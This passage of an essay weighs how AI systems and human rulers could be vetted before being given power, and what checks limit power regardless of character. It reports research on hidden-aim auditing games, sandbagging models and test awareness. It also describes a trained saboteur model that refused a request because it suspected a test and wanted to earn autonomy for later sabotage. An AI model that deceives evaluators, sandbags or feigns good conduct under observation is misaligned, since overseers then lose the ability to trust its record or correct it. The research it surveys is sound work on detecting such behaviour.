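The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 situations with 100 small variations of each, and the system's conduct depends only on the situation, there have been about 100 independent trials. The limit then rises to about 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures in a million decisions. The limit is the same if a badly motivated system recognises 99 per cent of the tests and behaves well in those, because only the other 100 provide evidence about its motives. If it recognises every test, its perfect record is no evidence of good motives.

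The limit also holds only if real use resembles the tests. Examiners can simulate a system taking permanent charge of a country, but a fully realistic trial would require putting the system in charge.

### Searching for planted flaws

Examiners can look for a system's hidden motives before it fails, and they can test their skill at this with an auditing game. One group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw, and another group tries to discover it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's hidden aim was to exploit errors in how its answers were scored. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found this aim.

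People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI auditors that could play it repeatedly. An auditor working alone found the hidden aim 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many auditors raised this to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the auditors, so these figures may overstate their ability.

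AuditBench widened the search to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained all the models not to confess. An AI auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. When the auditor could only hold ordinary conversations, at least one guess was right 35.5 per cent of the time, and the best extra tool raised this to 58 per cent. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor's success rate ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent, depending on how the researchers had trained the models.

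Tools for looking inside the models helped a little with the easiest group and made the auditor slightly worse with models that had stronger training in concealment. Access to a candidate's inner workings sounds like a decisive advantage over judging a human being, but in this study it wasn't one. (The auditor was a small model, and a more capable one might use the tools better.)

The value of passing such an audit depends on how many bad systems the auditors catch. Suppose 20 out of 100 systems have a hidden aim, and auditors never accuse an innocent one. If they catch 58 per cent of the bad systems, about 8 slip through, and nearly 10 per cent of the systems that pass are bad. If they catch 22 per cent, about 16 slip through, and 16 per cent of those that pass are bad, so the audit has achieved very little compared with the 20 per cent that were bad to begin with.

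Auditors sometimes accuse innocent systems. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could spot models that deliberately did badly in tests to hide their abilities. Most of the researchers worked at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. After 160 hours, the team had caught one of the two guilty models, missed the other and accused all three innocent ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would on average. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models to offer any statistical guarantee.

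Stopping models from deliberately underperforming worked better than detecting which ones were doing it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every model that had been holding back. It sometimes improved other models too, so an improvement didn't reliably show that a model had been holding back. This training helps examiners measure what a system can do, but nobody has an equivalent way to reveal its real motives.

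The most encouraging result comes from Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to study the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97 per cent confident about each of the three saboteurs.

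The AI auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Some conversations contained plain evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the auditor averaged over thousands of transcripts. Bowman found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the audit works against saboteurs that don't try to hide, which is the easiest and least worrying case.

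In all these studies, researchers planted the flaw themselves so they could check the auditors' answers. It is unclear whether accidental flaws would be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours leave clearer traces inside a model. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to hold back may never reason openly about doing so, which would deprive auditors of a possible clue.

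### Systems that recognise a test

One of Anthropic's saboteur models imitated good conduct in a simulated exchange. An employee claimed an emergency power that didn't exist and ordered the model to release another AI system outside the company. In its reasoning, the model wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that the release could cause a security incident. It then wrote that this might be a test, and that refusing could build trust and win it more autonomy for sabotage later. It refused, and an examiner who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good conduct.

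Treutlein and colleagues had trained that model on documents describing its sabotage, so the example is not evidence that ordinary models think this way. But ordinary models do notice tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). During one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

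The same research found that this awareness affects behaviour, with models taking fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test. Special training had cut one model's rate of covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but some of that drop may reflect a better ability to recognise tests rather than better motives.

Such figures cover only what a model writes down. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and training that discouraged it from mentioning tests might not stop it from recognising them. Human officials also behave better during inspections, but an inspector can visit a real office unannounced. Most AI tests use invented scenarios, which more capable systems will probably be better at spotting.

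### Retraining, and who runs the tests

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. A person's character rarely changes within days, but a developer can retrain an AI system in that time. If a system fails and its developer retrains it until it passes, the pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, because the training may have taught the system about the test.

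AI systems also help to build and test their successors. At Anthropic, existing Claude models generate training data, write research code and help assess whether new models are aligned, according to Treutlein and colleagues. A flaw in one model could therefore pass to the next through the training data, and a model helping to assess the new one could miss it.

Developers still run most of the tests themselves, as OpenAI did before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a partial solution by testing each other's models, since a rival has little reason to overlook a fault. But Anthropic says its tests looked for the most worrying things the models might attempt in simulated situations. They didn't try to estimate how often such situations would really arise, which a government would want to know when deciding whether to hand over power.

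### Recognising moral reasoning better than one's own

Philosophical aptitude is the hardest of the six conditions to test. McGrath's problem, that there is no equivalent of an eye exam for moral judgement, gets worse when the system is supposed to have better judgement than every examiner. The examiners gain no moral insight by obeying a system that always agrees with them, and when it disagrees, they have to work out whether it is right.

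Adelstein takes this up, again as Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*. He puts the chance that people could in principle build systems that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent. He ranks today's systems above most undergraduates and below doctoral students. To measure their progress, he would survey professional philosophers and build benchmarks. For systems beyond the human level, he proposes what he calls an escalating ladder:

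1. Philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever its conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the systems.
2. The result is a system somewhat better than the philosophers, because people can recognise better philosophy than they can write.
3. That system grades the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The second step is plausible. Many readers could tell that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last fifty years, was doing excellent work, though they couldn't have done it themselves.

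It is hard to grade an AI system's reasoning without regard to its conclusion. Adelstein admits that a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the earth is flat, shows that something has gone wrong with the reasoning. But suppose a system argues carefully that parents owe nothing special to their own children. If examiners mark it down for that conclusion, they are testing for agreement and will miss any moral discovery that shocks them. If they accept the conclusion because they can't find a flaw, they will also accept mistaken conclusions that are skilfully argued.

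Errors could build up along the ladder too. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of choosing a better successor, ten choices will all be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the people at the bottom couldn't tell which choice had gone wrong. Adelstein concedes that the ability to recognise better philosophy might run out at some level, and that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the ladder would give no way to choose between them. The ladder also relies on the kind of repeated self-evaluation that Fin Moorhouse doubted on the Forethought podcast. He and Adelstein also discussed there whether people could tell that a system had become superhuman at philosophy.

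Adelstein thinks a plan from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, may be more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. People would test the systems on questions in mathematics, physics and forecasting that have checkable answers. They would then trust the system that did best to answer questions that can't be checked.

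This is a serious attempt to connect moral judgement, which outsiders can't grade, to subjects they can. It has the same weakness as trusting virologists about risk because they know about viruses. A system with no concern for suffering could be the best forecaster in the world. Adelstein accepts that good moral reasoning may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which a forecasting contest wouldn't test. He also considers the objection that a system unable to feel pain might not grasp why pain is bad. He proposes having conscious systems do the moral thinking, but examiners would then need a test for consciousness, which nobody has.

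His other safeguard is to require several systems to agree. A government might require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before it gave them power, while human and AI investigators checked for collusion. This would protect well against a model that was secretly loyal to one company, but less well against mistakes the models share. On Goldman's account, a second opinion counts only if it was less likely to agree with a false claim than with a true one, and these companies train their models on much the same human writing.

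Examiners might learn more from moral questions that people have already settled. They could train a system only on texts from a society that took slavery for granted, let it reflect, and see whether it came to condemn slavery for good reasons. If several such systems did, that would be evidence that reflection helps them correct inherited errors. But the test would only check whether systems can reach moral views that people already hold, and handing over power would rely on their going beyond those views.

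Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and his writing on AI safety, has deeper doubts. Moorhouse also interviewed him, in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, about whether people must solve "metaphilosophy", the question of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct, before they can trust AI systems with the most important questions. Dai worries that without an answer nobody knows what to train for, and that training could easily produce a system that is good at persuading its examiners rather than at philosophical reasoning.

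Partial progress might even make matters worse. In a comment on *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands*, Dai notes that AI systems are so bad at philosophy that almost nobody trusts them with it, and fears that solving the easier problems would give people a false sense of security. Adelstein would prefer a more coherent Claude to most presidents, which suggests that people can come to trust AI early.

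Adelstein reasonably replies that people have made progress on some philosophical problems, even though evolution never selected them for it and they had no theory of how they did it. AI systems might do so too, and developers could train them for the purpose. This supports the claim that a wise system is possible, but it doesn't help anyone recognise one.

*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, a forum post, also argues that AI systems' philosophy is generally hard to judge, but that proofs are much easier. A proof in moral philosophy starts from assumptions that seem reasonable and derives a conclusion that many people reject. Anyone trained in logic can check the steps, even if the author is much cleverer than they are. An AI system could therefore prove to a parliament that its members' principles contradict each other, but the members would still have to decide which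 principle to give up.

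## Limits on power that do not depend on good character

None of the tests described so far is reliable enough to justify giving a person or an AI system large and permanent power. But a society can limit the power itself, so that choosing a bad ruler does less damage.

### Popper, Hume and Madison

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1945) asked how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He thought Plato had been wrong to centre political philosophy on who should rule, a question that naturally leads to answers like "the best" or "the wisest". Popper suspected that rulers had rarely been better or cleverer than average, but his argument requires only that some of them are bad.

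Popper calls a government a democracy if the people can remove it without bloodshed, and a tyranny if they can't. He concedes that a benevolent tyrant might have wiser policies, but he would still prefer a democracy with a bad policy as long as citizens can work peacefully to change it. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) adds that even a benevolent dictator robs everyone else of their responsibility. Donahue objects to AI rulers on similar grounds.

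Popper's view is harder to accept when a bad policy could release a virus than when it is a bad tax, because voters usually remove a government after the damage is done. Limits on what rulers can do while in office therefore matter more with a dangerous technology. Popper also observed that even the most powerful tyrant depends on his secret police and hangmen, so his power is never completely unchecked. That may stop being true if AI systems can do their work.

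In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave". He found it strange that this should be "true in politics" when it is "false in fact", and explained it by how people behave in groups. A man acting alone usually cares about his honour, but in a party he can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps it, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents. An assembly also decides by majority, so if 51 members out of 100 act from self-interest, the whole assembly acts as if nobody in it cared about the public. This is a risk for would-be guardians of a technology even if each of them is decent. A virologist who would be ashamed to endanger her neighbours if she acted alone might find it easier with the approval of 39 colleagues.

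In *The Federalist No. 51* (February 1788, reprinted by Founders Online), the future American president James Madison defended the proposed constitution and explained how to build a government without relying on its members' good character. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written the essay, but the evidence favours Madison.) If angels governed, Madison wrote, nobody would need to control the government. Since they don't, each branch must have the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Each branch should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing or paying the others' members. OpenAI's October 2025 structure did badly by this standard, because almost the same people sat on the controlling board and the board it controlled.

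Madison also considered protecting minorities through a hereditary or self-appointed ruler independent of society, but he thought this precarious because the ruler might side with the majority or turn on everyone. His own design has a weakness that Hume's remarks about parties help to explain. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politicians are often more loyal to their party than to their branch of government. A Congress led by the president's party then has little motive to resist him.

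### When delegation pays

Suppose that giving someone a power brings a gain B if she is trustworthy and a loss L if she isn't, compared with not giving it to her. If p is the probability that she is trustworthy, the expected result is

pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L / (B + L). If the possible loss is nine times the gain, so that B = 1 and L = 9, people should delegate only if they are more than 90 per cent sure of her. If they can take the power back in time to prevent 80 per cent of the loss, L falls to 1.8 and the threshold falls to 1.8 / 2.8, or about 64 per cent.

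| Gain | Possible loss | Share of loss that recall prevents | Required chance that she is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | None | 90% |
| 1 | 9 | 80% | 64% |
| 1 | 999 | None | 99.9% |
| 1 | 999 | 80% | 99.5% |

Recall also makes good conduct better evidence of good motives, for the same reason that a shorter job did in the model of imitation. Given the losses in the first two rows, the well-behaved candidate in that example would qualify for the one-year job with recall (71 per cent against a threshold of 64) but not for the ten-year job without it (20 per cent against 90).

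The last two rows show why making power revocable is a weaker safeguard against catastrophe. When the loss is 999, recall would have to prevent about 99.8 per cent of it to lower the threshold to 64 per cent, and removing people from power cannot take back a virus they have already released.

A defender of guardianship can reply that guardians might prevent a disaster as bad as the one they might cause, in which case the gain B equals the loss L and the threshold is only 50 per cent. This is the right way to argue for guardians, but B then depends on a forecast of what would happen without them, and the would-be guardians usually make that forecast. They also have to show that a narrower or shorter grant of power wouldn't achieve most of the same gain.

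### Whether distrust drives out good motives

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey objected that rules designed for knaves can turn decent people into knaves. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), he accepted that a constitution must deter people who would exploit it, but argued that it should also convey trust in citizens and politicians. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, describe two ways control can weaken good motives. People who feel controlled may stop relying on their own sense of duty because the rules already make them act, and they may also feel that nobody gives them credit for meaning well. A rule that people helped to make, or that they experience as supportive, can strengthen good motives.

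Their main evidence comes from tax evasion in the Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the third of cantons where citizens had the most direct say, through referendums and citizens' meetings, the share of income that people hid from tax authorities was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons. In the third that left most decisions to elected representatives, it was about 4 points above the average. These figures allow for differences in income, tax rates, fines and the chance of an audit. Fines and audits had no clear effect on evasion.

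The data are old, and a canton whose people trust each other might have both more referendums and less tax evasion. Feld and Frey surveyed the cantons' tax authorities and found that the authorities' treatment of taxpayers also varied with citizens' political rights, so considerate officials may partly explain the lower evasion.

Even if direct democracy makes taxpayers more honest, that is a poor argument for trusting rulers. A referendum lets citizens overrule politicians, so the Swiss cantons with the most honest taxpayers also gave citizens the most control over their government. This evidence supports trusting citizens and is compatible with checking rulers closely.

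Experiments have tested the effect of control more directly. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had one person decide how much money to give up to benefit another. The recipient could first set a minimum, and most people gave less when the recipient did so. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with 476 people and found the same reaction, but it was usually too small to make control counterproductive.

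Checks can be worth having even if they drive away some good people. Suppose 80 per cent of officials are trustworthy, each trustworthy official produces a benefit of 1, and each untrustworthy one causes a loss of 9. Without checks, the expected result per official is 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), a loss of 1. If strict checks reduce the trustworthy share to 70 per cent but prevent 80 per cent of the loss, the expected result is 0.7 − (0.3 × 1.8), a gain of 0.16.

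### What each safeguard still requires people to trust

Popper compared institutions to fortresses, which must be well designed and well manned. Every safeguard requires trusting somebody, but some require much less trust than others.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Use of the power for other purposes | Whoever writes and interprets the mandate |
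| Divided control | Abuse by one person acting alone | That the holders won't work together against the public |
| Fixed terms and removal | How long abuse can last | Whoever can remove the holder, and that the holder will go |
| Outside audit | Hidden abuse | The auditor, and whoever acts on the findings |
| Random selection of citizens | Power-seekers putting themselves forward | Whoever runs the lottery and briefs the members |
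| Right to copy and leave | A leader's hold over unwilling followers | That extra copies are safe |

A narrow mandate works best when anyone can check whether the holder has kept to it. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 per cent, and the Bank's governor must explain any miss of more than one percentage point in a public letter. A mandate to "prevent catastrophe" would be much looser, because guardians could call almost anything a precaution.

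Divided control makes abuse less likely but makes it easier to block proper actions. Launching an American nuclear missile takes at least two officers. If each officer has a 20 per cent chance of being untrustworthy, independently of the other, the chance that both are is 4 per cent. But the chance that at least one is untrustworthy, and could block a proper order, is 36 per cent. Divided control is therefore best for actions that are safe to delay. It can also make it harder to remove people from power. Popper opposed proportional representation partly because it leads to coalitions, whose members can blame each other until voters no longer know whom to dismiss.

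Whoever can remove an official also has power over her. Between July 2019 and March 2021, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors while pressing for lower interest rates. The power to remove an official helps the public only if the person who holds it has better judgment than the official, or answers to voters who do.

The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on a random group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and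 the factories polluted less. Auditors in both systems came from the same profession, so the improvement came from better incentives, not from finding more honest people.

A lottery gives someone who craves power no better chance than anyone else. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 randomly selected members and a judge as chair, recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban the following year. But people can decline to serve, so the members partly select themselves. People also have to trust the organisers, who could rig the lottery as Plato's rulers rigged theirs. In early 2018 the Irish organisers discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random, and removed the seven.

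Some open-source projects, whose code anyone may copy and change, have a leader with the final say, whom programmers jokingly call a "benevolent dictator for life". Guido van Rossum held this position for the programming language Python until 2018. Such a leader can't do much harm to users who can copy the project and continue it themselves. In 2014, developers unhappy with how a company was running Node.js started a copy called io.js. The two projects reunited the next year under an independent foundation.

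This safeguard is poorly suited to a dangerous technology. If any of the forty virologists could copy the virus and leave, nobody could dominate the rest, but several laboratories might soon hold the virus, and it could escape from any of them.

The Cambridge review board combined several of these limits. Its lay members had a narrow task and a short term, and the city council could overrule them.

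### Who guards the guardians

Each safeguard relies on another person, who may also need watching, and if every guard needs another guard, no number of guards is enough. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize for his work on designing economic rules, took up this problem in his prize lecture. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, contrasts Juvenal with Glaucon, who says in Plato's *Republic* that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz thinks that both are too sweeping, and describes several ways in which the chain can end:

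- A physical device can enforce a rule without a guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit.
- Some people are honest and also have enough power or respect to restrain others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors", and thinks they are rare but real.
- Voters can act as the highest guardians. They are also the people whom the lowest guardians are supposed to protect, so they have a reason of their own to watch.
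- Guards can watch each other in a circle, with the second watching the first, the third watching the second, and the first watching the third.
- Ambition can do the work of honesty. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials caught them in a sting that helped the officials' own careers.

His answer shows that the chain need not be endless, since it can stop at anyone who gains by enforcing the rules. It doesn't show that every society has such people in the right places. The circle also fails if the three guards agree to share the treasure. Hurwicz assumes that watchers can detect wrongdoing, but voters can't see how a secret technology is used, so they are poorly placed to punish its misuse. For the forty virologists, the chain might have to end with a few legislators cleared to see the secrets and a rival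 laboratory that would gain by exposing a mistake.

### Choosing leaders from among themselves

Groups of experts often choose a leader from their own members, which gives each candidate a reason to vote dishonestly. An ambitious virologist might withhold support from her most able colleague to improve her own chances. Officials who rate their peers, as Daniel Bell recommends, face the same temptation. A voting rule is impartial if no member's vote can affect whether that member wins.

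Impartial rules can pick the candidate with less support. Suppose two candidates, Anna and Ben, support each other, and a rule that doesn't use chance must pick one of them. If it picks Anna and Ben then withdraws his support for her, the rule can't switch to Ben, because he would have won by changing his own vote. It must still pick Anna, even though she now has no supporters and Ben has one.

In *Sum of Us* (2011), Noga Alon and colleagues proved that every such rule can fail this badly, whatever the size of the group, if it must choose a fixed number of members but not all of them. In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (2013), Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin studied groups in which everyone nominates one other person. They found that no impartial rule can guarantee both that anyone nominated by everyone else wins and that anyone with no nominations loses.

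Splitting the group at random avoids this problem. The forty virologists could split into twenty voters and twenty candidates, and the voters would then choose one of the candidates. Nobody could gain by lying, because no one who voted could win. The most popular virologist has a one-in-two chance of being a candidate, and if she is, about half of her supporters will be voters. On average, the winner therefore has at least a quarter as many supporters as she does. Alon and colleagues proved that a method of this kind does better as the number of winners grows. Felix Fischer and Max Klimm later found a more complicated method for choosing a single winner, which raises the guaranteed average from a quarter to half.

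Impartial selection removes one motive for dishonest voting, but members can still trade favours, and it doesn't correct a bias that the whole group shares.

### Applying these limits to AI

AI developers who voluntarily promise to admit outside evaluators can still change the terms. A law can require an audit, but it has to be precise about who must have one. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires a yearly independent bias audit of software that employers use to screen job applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked at 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Employers could largely decide whether their software was covered, so outsiders couldn't tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law.

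California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower law in 2025 required large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It didn't require an outside audit, so it relied more on what the companies said about themselves.

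The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, and allows a public body, the AI Office, to test the models itself. This relies less on trust in the developer than a published policy does, but more on the competence of the AI Office. None of these laws copies the system that worked in Gujarat. A regulator could copy it by charging developers a fee, assigning auditors at random and having a second team repeat some of the auditors' tests.

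Passing an audit also doesn't show why a company should hold the power at all. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a perfectly benevolent AI system could still lack authority in the eyes of the people it governs. His example is the Oversight Board, which the social media company Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. Such a board can make the decisions less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify Meta making the rules for public speech. Abiri wants recognised public institutions to set the most important rules and to give people an impartial way to challenge both decisions and rules.

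*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and businesses, with checks and balances among all four. This would help people notice power that an AI system holds in practice but that nobody formally granted it. But Madison's method requires each centre to have its own motive to resist the others. An AI system that obeys its developer would only add to the developer's power, and people are trying to avoid AI systems with ambitions of their own.

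The other safeguards could apply to an AI system much as they do to an official. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its water supply. The council could limit the system to that task, make the arrangement expire after two years, and require two separate bodies to approve any change the developer makes to the system. It could also install mechanical valves that cap the dose of chemicals no matter what the system orders, a physical device of the kind Hurwicz describes. But the council can take the power back only if enough engineers still know how to run the pumps. A system far more capable than its overseers could make several of these checks fail together, so the limits are most useful while people can still understand what the system does.

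### The case against checks

Defenders of guardianship can object that checks are slow, reveal secrets and need overseers as competent as the guardians. They may add that such overseers, if they existed, could serve as the guardians.

A four-month review is useless against an outbreak that doubles every three days. But people can grant emergency powers in advance and make them expire, which works only if somebody else is strong enough to enforce the expiry date. The Roman republic appointed dictators to deal with particular crises, normally for no more than six months, and for about three centuries they generally stepped down on time. The arrangement broke down in 82 BC, when Sulla, a general whose army had just captured Rome, became dictator without a time limit.

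Secrecy is a good reason to limit the number of overseers, but a weak reason to have none. If each person who knows a dangerous method has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among forty virologists is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Adding five overseers who also know the method raises it to about 36 per cent. If those three extra points are unacceptable, checking whether all forty virologists need to know the method is a better first step than removing the overseers.

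The objection about competence is harder to answer. The people who understand a new technology best often work for its developers or hope to, and a regulator who can't follow the work may approve everything or block everything. But overseers don't need to match the guardians in every way, as long as they can check the results or, like the Cambridge board, hear from experts who disagree. The defender is also wrong that competent overseers might as well rule, because an overseer who can only refuse permission has much less to gain from abusing her position than a guardian who can do whatever she likes.

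Checks can also reduce the gain from delegating power, and the delegation formula can include this. If they halve the gain from 1 to 0.5 but still reduce the loss from 9 to 1.8, the threshold rises from 64 to 78 per cent, which is still easier to meet than the 90 per cent required without checks. Checks do more harm than good when delay causes a disaster that only the guardians could have prevented. A defender who can show that such an emergency is likely has a good case for letting a few people act first and explain afterwards. That case does not justify letting them keep the power once the emergency is over.
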